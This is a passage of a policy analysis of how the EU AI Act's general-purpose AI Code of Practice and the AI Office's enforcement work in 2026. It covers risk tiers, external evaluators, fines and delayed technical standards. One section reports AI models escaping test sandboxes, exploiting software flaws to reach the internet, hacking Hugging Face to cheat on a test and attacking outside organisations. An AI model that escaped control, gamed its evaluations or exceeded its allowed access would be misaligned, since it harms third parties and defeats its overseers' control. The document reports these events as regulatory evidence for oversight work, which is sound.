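so the Office would more often than not see nothing wrong. With 50 samples the chance exceeds 99 percent. The Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and that power may matter more than the minimum of five.

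The Office may also see the report too late to influence the release, because the signatory doesn't have to submit it until the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim version explains why the risks are acceptable.

Measure 3.5 lets outsiders examine the model after release, in addition to the external evaluation that the Code requires beforehand. The signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This includes access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, if there is one. The signatory chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow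 certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Article 55(1) has no such requirements. But "adequate" could mean two evaluators or twenty, and a signatory can skip the measure for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed.

Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to assess, at least every 12 months after releasing a model, whether its Framework still suits the risks and whether it has followed the Framework. The assessment must list any departures and the reasons for them. A serious incident, a near miss or a material change in a model's abilities can make the assessment due sooner. The Office can easily check that an assessment exists and addresses both questions, but it has more difficulty telling whether a company has been honest about its own lapses. The outside evaluators may notice some of them.

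### Choices left to the signatory

In other places the Code defers the detail again, leaving the company to decide what its own duty requires. Measure 4.1 requires "appropriate" risk tiers and an "appropriate" safety margin but gives no figure for either. The Code does not define acceptable risk as a probability or an amount of harm, and a signatory may express its risk estimate in a word such as "moderate".

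Measure 6.1 does the same for security, although it sets a firmer minimum. Every signatory has to guard against outsiders who are not working for a government, which the glossary describes as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with attack infrastructure already in place. The signatory decides which stronger attackers to expect. The appendix lists concrete safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication and encryption of the model's weights, but a signatory may replace any of them with something that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because stealing it would then gain a thief little.

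The glossary limits this freedom somewhat. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so convenience alone is not enough. It defines "best practice" as what providers accept as the best methods, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. Where the Code requires the state of the art, a signatory therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. This gives companies less room to lower the duty by all doing poor work, although they still produce much of the research at the forefront.

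### Two developers with the same score

Suppose two signatories, Alder and Birch, have each built a model that scores 55 out of 100 on the same test of skill at making biological weapons. The risk becomes unacceptable without further safeguards at a score of 40 in Alder's Framework and 70 in Birch's.

Both companies might satisfy Measure 4.1. Their tiers concern a capability and are measurable, as the measure requires. The measure also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. Birch already has one at 70, but Alder needs to add a second tier above 55, say at 80. Each company must then explain how it uses its tiers and justify why they keep the risk acceptable.

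Birch may release its model if 15 points are an appropriate safety margin and the model's other risks are acceptable. Alder has to add safeguards and reassess before it can release an equally capable model. The more cautious company therefore has more work to do, which gives it a reason to move its limit towards Birch's.

The AI Office could contest Birch's limit on several grounds:

- **The justification:** Birch must show why a score just below 70 is acceptable. If trained biologists average 50 on the test, that will be difficult. The Model Report must compare the model's score with human scores where they are available.
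- **The safety margin:** If the test has 100 questions, chance alone puts the model's true score anywhere from about 45 to 65. Suppose that outside evaluators with better techniques raise the result to 65. The range then becomes roughly 56 to 74, which crosses Birch's limit. Measure 4.1 expressly tells signatories to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities.
- **The state of the art:** Both the Framework and the evaluations must be at least state of the art. Alder's limit of 40 would be some evidence that Birch's is out of date, but Alder might simply be overcautious.
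- **The purpose of the Code:** A recital, or introductory clause, records that signatories will interpret every measure in the light of its objective, to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If Birch chose 70 only because its model scored less, the limit would be measurable and still not "appropriate".

Birch could point out that another recital requires the effort a company puts into assessment to be proportionate to the risk, and that recitals normally help to interpret duties without creating new ones. Birch could also produce experts who consider the test a poor guide to real laboratory work.

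Changes to the limit could also cause a dispute. If Birch's next model scores 72, Birch might raise the limit to 85. The Code does not forbid this, but Birch would have to record how and why it changed its Framework and give the Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The Office would have reason to question an explanation written just after an inconvenient test result.

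The Office cannot apply Alder's limit to Birch, because the final Code has no shared scale. It has to show that Birch's own reasoning fails, which takes technical staff and time. But Article 55(1) alone would not clearly have required Birch to write down any limit. The Code makes Birch commit to a number and a justification before release, which gives the Office something definite to challenge.

### How far existing tests cover the risks

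Alder and Birch at least used the same test. The sides in a real dispute may not, as Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) found in *Bench-2-CoP* when they compared popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with the abilities and tendencies listed in the Code. They examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which appeared in AI developers' own reports. Experts labelled 597 questions by hand, and the researchers then used the AI model that agreed best with those labels to classify the whole set.

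The Code does not link its lists of abilities and tendencies to the four compulsory risks, so Prandi and colleagues made those links themselves. One question can count towards several risks.

| Compulsory risk | Questions with any link to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
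| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading human oversight |

The 88 percent figure for manipulation is misleading because most of those questions test whether a model makes false statements or shows social bias. Only 0.3 percent of all the questions concern manipulation itself. The other shares also overstate coverage. Most of the questions linked to loss of control are classed as tests of misalignment with human intentions, but they largely test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. No question covers a model's ability to replicate itself or carry out AI research.

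Developers may test for these risks in ways that these numbers don't capture. Two of the six benchmarks specialise in social bias and false statements, and the other four are broader. Prandi and colleagues left out specialised tests of dangerous abilities, including a biosecurity test that they found in reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from outside organisations. Their list of 13 abilities and nine tendencies differs slightly from the final Code's 14 and ten, and their snapshot dates from 2025.

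The study does show that a signatory could not meet its evaluation duties by reporting scores on familiar public benchmarks. It has to find or build more specialised tests, so the company that sets the limit often also chooses the test. Article 55(1) of the Act calls for "standardised protocols", and if few exist for the most serious risks, the general duty gives the Office little to enforce. The Code's requirements for valid and reproducible tests are more useful there, because the Office can apply them to a test that nobody else uses.

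### The claim that the Code exceeds the Act

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, complaining that it went far beyond the scope of the Act. Several measures support that complaint if the Code is compared with the wording of Article 55(1). The Code covers free access for outside evaluators and how a company divides responsibility among its executives, neither of which the article mentions. The article does not require forecasts either, but the Code requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. The signatory must also outline the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, which is commercially sensitive information.

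Defenders of the Code can answer that a broad duty includes the steps needed to carry it out. A provider can hardly mitigate a risk it has not measured, and a forecast helps it prepare safeguards in time. The Act's preamble also mentions accountability and governance processes as part of managing systemic risk. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) notes that Article 56 requires the Code to cover "at least" the Act's obligations, which suggests that lawmakers did not see them as an upper limit.

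Providers do not have to sign the Code, but those that don't must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2), and the Office may well judge adequacy against the Code. If it does, measures that go beyond the Act could in effect bind companies that never accepted them. Industry's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act would then be serious, particularly for the information about future plans, which is only loosely connected to the risks of the model on sale. The complaint is much weaker against the ban on releasing a model with unacceptable risks, because a provider that released one would struggle to argue that it had mitigated the risks as the Act requires.

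### The claim that the Code falls short

Civil society critics argue that the Code lets companies do less than the Act intended. Their best evidence is Measure 4.1, which lets each signatory decide how much systemic risk to accept, whereas the Act obliges providers to mitigate such risks whatever they think of them. Industry replies that no one can reduce these risks to zero, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. That is true, but it does not explain why the company that profits from the release should decide.

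The exemption for similarly safe models is another weak point. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the safe reference for others, even if it never went through the Code's assessment. The signatory needs enough information about that model and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. These older references matter less each year, because a new model qualifies only if it scores no higher than its reference on relevant tests, and the most advanced models now score higher than the older ones. But signatories may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk. A developer could therefore release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and each assessed against its predecessor, and avoid external evaluation throughout. The AI Office could object that the increases were material when taken together,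 but the Code has no explicit rule for adding them up.

The Code's minimum for security could also fall short of the Act. Protection against a criminal group with €1 million is arguably not "adequate" under Article 55(1) for a model that a foreign government would want to steal, but a signatory that prepared for nothing stronger could cite the Code's minimum.

A gap in the Code does not, however, change the Act. The chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Office could in principle demand more from a signatory that had carried out every measure. That company could fairly object that it had relied on the document the Act directed it to use.

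## What holds companies to the Code

The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the Code. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for infringing the Act, withholding information or supplying misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. The Code influences companies indirectly, because the Commission has to decide whether a provider has met the Act's general duties, and the Code is the most detailed account of how to meet them.

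### How the Act gives the Code weight

Article 56 requires the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to assess whether a code covers the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Commission and the Board found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before those duties started to apply. A signatory can therefore rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard replaces it. But following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Office can ask for more without first having to rebut a presumption that the signatory complies.

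The original Article 56 also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the Union. The Act did not define that phrase. In EU data protection law, similar wording lets companies in every member state rely on a code without obliging anyone to join it, so approval might not have bound companies that refused to sign. The Commission had not used this power when the Digital Omnibus removed it in July 2026.

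The Commission also has a stronger power: it can write common rules by implementing act, and these would bind every provider. But it can do so only if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the existing one inadequate. One company's refusal to sign meets neither condition. If most large developers abandoned the Code, the Office could perhaps argue that it no longer met its objectives, but the Office would then be reversing its own finding that the Code was adequate.

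The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that companies that have not signed the Code show they comply with the law by comparing their own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, under the guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. Refusing to sign is therefore lawful but likely to mean more work.

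Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made under a code when it sets the amount. The ceiling is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the Commission took a tenth off that maximum because the company had kept its commitments, signing would have saved it €60 million. The Act does not fix any such discount, however, and a company that signed the Code and ignored it might get none. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for every breach it covers, including withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for that.

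A voluntary promise can also become a legal duty. If the AI Office identifies a systemic risk, the company may offer commitments to address it, and the Commission can make them binding under Article 93. For example, a company that had dropped one of the Code's safeguards could promise to restore it. If the company then broke that promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

### Who signed and what refusal has cost

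Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it.

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no action against Meta over its refusal, and it had no power to punish the refusal itself. Any burden on Meta so far has been additional questions and paperwork. Outsiders cannot measure that burden, partly because the Commission's Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the first requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

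OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies under the closest public scrutiny, both signed the Code. Their models hacked outside organisations during tests, and those incidents have influenced the Commission's priorities more than who signed. A company deciding in late 2026 whether to sign would therefore have little evidence that signing brings leniency or that refusing brings trouble.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

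The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if those talks are not enough, according to its help page for companies, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It held such talks for a year before it could compel anyone to answer.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
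| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Used in August and again in the autumn |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or appoint experts to do so | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Interim measures | Keep a model off the market in an urgent case | None announced |
| Fines (Article 101) | Open proceedings and fine the provider | Proceedings reportedly in preparation, no fine |

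Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to add safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Until then, it can use this part of the Act to ask about the company's safeguards, but it cannot order better ones based on written answers alone.

Lawmakers also deferred the detail of these powers, and here the later text is firmer than the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and any access the company gives its own employees. The Commission may also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do. A company would now struggle to argue that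 evaluators need only the access an ordinary customer has.

Even before it opens proceedings, the Commission can use the same regulation to prevent a model from going on the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first examination points to an infringement. A company might challenge this in court, because the regulation rests on two provisions about evaluations and the procedure for fines, neither of which is an obvious basis for blocking a product. Companies have other protections, including at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026. It gives the Commission five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine.

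### From the first requests to the threat of proceedings

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. They went to more than 30 providers, according to a news report cited in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The Office asked how companies protect their models from security threats, let independent outsiders test them, and monitor them after release. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. The Commission separately pressed companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

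The Code requires outside testing in many cases, but Article 55(1) does not mention it, so the Office's question about such testing suggests that it is using the Code as a guide to what the Act's general duties involve. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, similarly thinks the requests show that the Office expects a company either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters by another route. If so, Meta could choose its own methods but could not ignore the subjects that the chapters cover. This is the best evidence so far that the Code has given the Act's brief duties more content, even for companies that rejected it. The evidence is still indirect, since a question is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

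The Commission's public tone hardened in September. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported on 9 October 2026 that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their AI systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to the Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is a small but concrete sign that the Office assesses the content of what companies submit, not just whether they submit it.

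The Commission asked more questions in November, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

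Four months without a fine is not by itself a sign of weakness. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission opened its first proceedings under that law within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph says those cases still changed behaviour because platforms saw the Commission asking detailed questions and publishing preliminary findings. The AI Office has asked such questions but has not yet published findings.

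### Tests that go wrong before release

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the Act covers testing. In July 2026, as Stan describes, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

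Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it does not fit an escape well. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, The New York Times concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell into an unclear area of the law for this reason.

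The Commission interprets the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. Article 55(1) partly supports this interpretation, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the exclusion removed everything that happens before release, the word "development" would cover little. A company could reply that the word would still cover further work on a model already on sale.

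Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori regards the Act as product legislation, organised around the moment a product goes on the market. The remedies reflect that, since the Commission gains little by withdrawing a model that isn't on the market.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg about a narrower argument, that the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a company already sells one powerful model and an unreleased successor escapes from a test, the Office could argue, without challenging the test itself, that the company's Framework had never dealt properly with the risk of losing control of its models.

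Stan describes Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that escaped, as the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on an exclusion for models that are not on that market.

The Hugging Face breach happened before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI already had duties under the Act, but it could object that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission's case would be safer if it relied on failures that continued into August or later.

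The Code applies to testing more clearly than the Act does. Its ban on proceeding when risks are unacceptable covers a model's development as well as its release. OpenAI and Anthropic also committed to reassessing risks after a serious incident and to reporting cybersecurity incidents. But a voluntary document cannot expand the Commission's powers. If the EU's courts decided that the Act does not cover testing, a signatory that broke the Code during a test would have broken only a voluntary commitment. The Code would help to show what a careful developer should have done if the courts decided that the Act does cover testing.

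Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should examine whether companies are keeping these commitments. Pandit also wants regulators to spell out which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has solved the problem. Pandit thinks restricting sales may achieve less, because a company can shut down one model and carry on with another.

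### Forty people and the work they have

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The figure of 40 and Stan's figure of 36 are both well below the 100 that the safety chapter's experts wanted. According to Christoph, the campaign group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

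Those experts had expected 5 to 15 companies to fall under the safety chapter's duties. If 40 people split their time equally among 15 companies, there would be fewer than three people per company to read its Framework and Model Reports, follow up its incidents and test its models. The Digital Omnibus has given the Office more to do, including supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

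The Commission can add to this capacity by appointing independent experts to evaluate a model, and its 60-member Scientific Panel can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control. But most panel members work in academia and advise the Commission alongside their other work.

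Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" it should be. The record so far is consistent with both complaints. By early December, the Office had used only written questions, the formal tool that requires the fewest resources from a small office.

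The lack of binding powers also seems to have caused delays before August. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency while access was still voluntary. On 10 September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited three months for the company's most powerful model. Since August the Commission has been able to set a deadline for such access, but somebody still has to design and run the tests.

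### Interpretation in place of revision

The Commission had published no revised version of the Code by early December 2026, but it has begun to add detail by interpreting the existing text. The clearest example is Commitment 8, on responsibility for systemic risk. It requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities (Measure 8.1), give the people who hold them "appropriate" resources (Measure 8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). On a lenient reading, a company could meet all three requirements by producing an organisation chart.

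The European Commission's report of 28 October 2026 covers how signatories should interpret these measures and what they should do first, with a focus on Measure 8.1. The analysis starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then moves to the surrounding text and related law, and then to the measure's purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law: a duty must be proportionate, and an interpretation should give a provision practical effect. Finally, it compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

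Suppose a company makes one executive responsible both for releasing a model and for checking afterwards that the release was safe. The company has allocated the responsibilities, so it might claim to have followed Measure 8.1. But interpreting the measure in light of its purpose would count against the company, because a check is of little use when people are checking their own decisions. Safety-critical industries commonly separate the two roles for that reason.

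This kind of guidance can strengthen a loose duty without a new vote or further negotiation with companies. But the report's checklist does not bind companies or courts, and a company with good reasons can organise itself differently. The report also covers only one of the safety chapter's ten commitments. The measure on risk tiers, where each company sets its own limit, arguably needs similar guidance more urgently.

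### What companies have changed

The main AI developers now publish Frameworks for managing severe risks, but a signatory's Framework is weak evidence that the Code changed anything. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023 and Google followed in 2024, all before the first draft of the Code. Meta published one in February 2025 and then refused to sign the Code. California's SB 53 now requires one too.

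The content of the Frameworks could be better evidence if companies added something the Code requires that they had previously left out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers a way to look for such additions. Its criteria include an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees decisions about risk, which are close to the responsibilities in Commitment 8. Researchers could grade the same company's Framework before and after it signed, and compare the change with Meta's. But these criteria only assess what a Framework contains, so a company could score well without doing what it had written, which is the problem Edelman found in American workplaces.

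Incident reports are better evidence of conduct because a company has to admit that something went wrong. OpenAI publicly confirmed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, and Euractiv reported that the company had notified the EU of it under the Act. The Act and the Code seem to have worked as intended here, before the Commission could fine anyone. But OpenAI had not reported an incident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged this and that the Act required a report.

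OpenAI may have improved its reporting between the May and July incidents, or it may have reported only the breach that was harder to keep quiet. If the company did miss a required report in May, the Commission would have a comparatively simple case, because it would not have to prove that a risk tier was too lax or a safeguard inadequate. It would still have to show that the duty to report applied to a test.

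An open letter to EU leaders in autumn 2026 described a more general weakness, arguing that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Its signatories included three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked the EU to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Uuk, who summarised the letter, works for the Future of Life Institute, which also favours strict enforcement.

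The criticism is largely fair, because the Code lets a company choose its own tests and external evaluators. The Commission could verify a result by rerunning the test with the access its new regulation provides. Computing power figures are harder to check, because the Office would need records of a training run that may have ended months earlier.

Employees could expose some false declarations that the Office would otherwise miss. When enforcement began, the Office opened a confidential channel for people who work with model providers to report possible breaches, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer who knew that a company had omitted a bad result from its Model Report could tell the Office which test to ask about. The Office opened a separate channel for firms that build products on the models,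 which may notice dangerous behaviour that the developer did not report.

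## When the detail arrives late: technical standards and the postponed high-risk rules

The Code appeared shortly before the duties it explains began to apply. The AI Act's high-risk duties, which cover uses such as sorting job applications and rating people's credit, depended instead on harmonised standards. Those standards were so late that the EU changed the law to postpone the duties. A third set of duties, on marking AI-generated content, started in August 2026 with its own code of practice. Because all three sets are in the same law, comparing them helps show when late detail delays a duty.

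### From a request to a citation

The high-risk requirements are mostly open-ended. Article 15, for example, requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without giving a number. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, point out that a firm has to choose a number before it can turn those words into a pass-or-fail test. They built 43 automatic checks in which the firm declares and justifies every threshold, which makes the choice visible but still leaves it to the firm.

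A harmonised standard can take part of that choice away from the firm. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe how one comes into being:

1. The Commission sends the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, a request that names the legal provisions and sets target dates.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text with its working groups. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.
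3. An annex matches the standard's requirements to provisions of the Act, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.
4. National standards bodies comment on the draft in an enquiry and then hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements listed in the standard's annex. Suppose a company sells credit-rating software and follows a standard that covers accuracy but not the quality of training data. The company is presumed to meet the accuracy requirement, but it still has to show by its own methods that its data are good enough. Without a standard, it would have to defend every method itself.

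Even a finished standard may not set the minimum performance a system must reach. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set thresholds for every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want separate documents to set the thresholds for each sector. Until those exist, a firm might gain the presumption of conformity by measuring accuracy properly and then choosing its own minimum. That choice would then have more legal protection than the risk tiers a signatory sets under the Code, which gives no such presumption.

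### Why the standards were late

The Commission requested the standards in 2023, before the Act's text was final, and amended the request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish by August 2025, a year before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. In April 2025 they told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. They said the extra time would let them reach consensus and make sure the standards reflected the state of the art, and that drafts still had to go through editing, assessment by the Commission, consultation and votes.

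Bisconti and Galisai add a technical reason for the delay. A standard works only if two laboratories can run the same test and get similar results, but an AI model may answer the same question differently each time. Its developer may also update it after release, so a test at launch can soon be out of date. Methods for measuring bias and robustness are also immature. Slow procedure and difficult subject matter probably both contributed to the delay, though nobody has shown how many months each added.

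In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that they called exceptional and temporary (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the formal vote on a standard if its enquiry went well, and to leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. Two weeks earlier they had stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the trade union confederation ETUC.

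MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key participants opposed the departure from consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups and the public enquiry would still see every draft. But under the faster procedure, if an outsider such as a consumer group finds a weak requirement during the enquiry, the committee may not correct it until the second edition, and firms that follow the first edition will have the presumption of conformity in the meantime.

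The new target for the standards was the last quarter of 2026. Duties for systems such as recruitment software were due to start on 2 August 2026, so even under the accelerated plan the standards would have arrived two to five months late.

### A start date tied to readiness

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the detail. The Commission would first have confirmed that firms had enough support to comply. According to CMS, the duties would then have applied six months later to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and 12 months later to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Without that confirmation, they would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

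The condition was itself open-ended. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, explained that the support had to be "adequate" and could include standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The Commission could therefore have decided that guidelines were enough and started the duties without waiting for every standard.

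Parliament and the Council dropped this mechanism. The final text, European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made the two latest dates the fixed start dates. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties would have applied under its proposal to recruitment software from 1 September 2027 and to lifts from 1 March 2028. Under the final text, they start three months later for recruitment software and five months later for lifts, and finishing the standards early does not bring those dates forward.

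Fixing the dates also reduced the incentive for firms on JTC 21 to delay. Under the proposal, each month of delay could have given them another month before the duties applied, up to the final deadline. Now they gain nothing from a late standard unless lawmakers postpone the duties again. Under the Omnibus's preamble, the Commission should have support ready "in due time", with no penalty if it does not. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, firms will have to comply with the Act's general wording.

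The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

### More than a change of date

The Commission said its proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it changed neither the substantive requirements nor the range of regulated systems. It called the amendments technical and did not carry out an impact assessment, though it estimated that the whole package could save €297 million to €433 million. The wording of the high-risk requirements did survive almost intact, but they protect nobody until they apply, and the Act gives lasting privileges to systems that reach the market before then.

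Under Article 111, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same program for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet them from the first sale. The preamble adds that one lawful sale before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model.

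This exemption may be narrow, because companies update AI software often and a regulator could treat an update as a significant change. But "significant" is another open-ended word. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The delay also suspends rights outside the postponed chapter. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a high-risk system has contributed to certain decisions about them. The Commission acknowledges in its slides that such provisions have no practical effect yet, because no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules start. A rejected job applicant can still rely on discrimination and data protection law.

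The Omnibus created a new deferral for AI in machinery. The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to these products. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, the machinery rules could have the gap that lawmakers said they wanted to avoid.

### The fallback that the Commission did not use

The Act's own remedy for late standards was common specifications, which Article 41 allows if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable period. A firm that followed them would have had the same presumption of conformity as one that followed a standard.

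In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Euronews that the Commission "might consider temporary alternative solutions" if the delay caused problems. By December it had chosen guidelines, which its slides describe as a bridge that would let work on the standards continue. This suggests that the Commission did not want to replace the committees' work with its own.

The wording of Article 41 gave the Commission some reason for caution about adopting its own specifications. CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline but were still promising standards for 2026, so a critic could have argued that suitable standards were likely within a reasonable period. The Commission would also have had to repeal its specifications once it cited standards on the same requirements. And its officials would have faced the same immature test methods as JTC 21, with less expertise in each sector.

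Guidelines are quicker to issue, since national representatives do not have to vote on them, but they are not binding and give firms no presumption of conformity. The preamble to the Omnibus lists late common specifications and guidance among the reasons for postponing the duties, although the Commission was responsible for writing both.

Lack of time only partly excuses the Commission. It knew about the delay by April 2025, more than 15 months before the duties were due to apply. The experts who wrote the Code went from first draft to final text in only eight months. Their task was easier in some ways, because the Code did not have to suit dozens of sectors or support a legal presumption. But the Commission could at least have tried to write specifications for a few requirements, such as record-keeping, that did not involve deciding how accurate a medical system should be.

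### Two codes that were ready in time

The Code was late too, appearing ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. Providers had about three weeks to study the finished text before their duties began, but the Commission could not fine them until a year after that. The Act had included this gap from the start, so providers had time to adjust without any change to the law.

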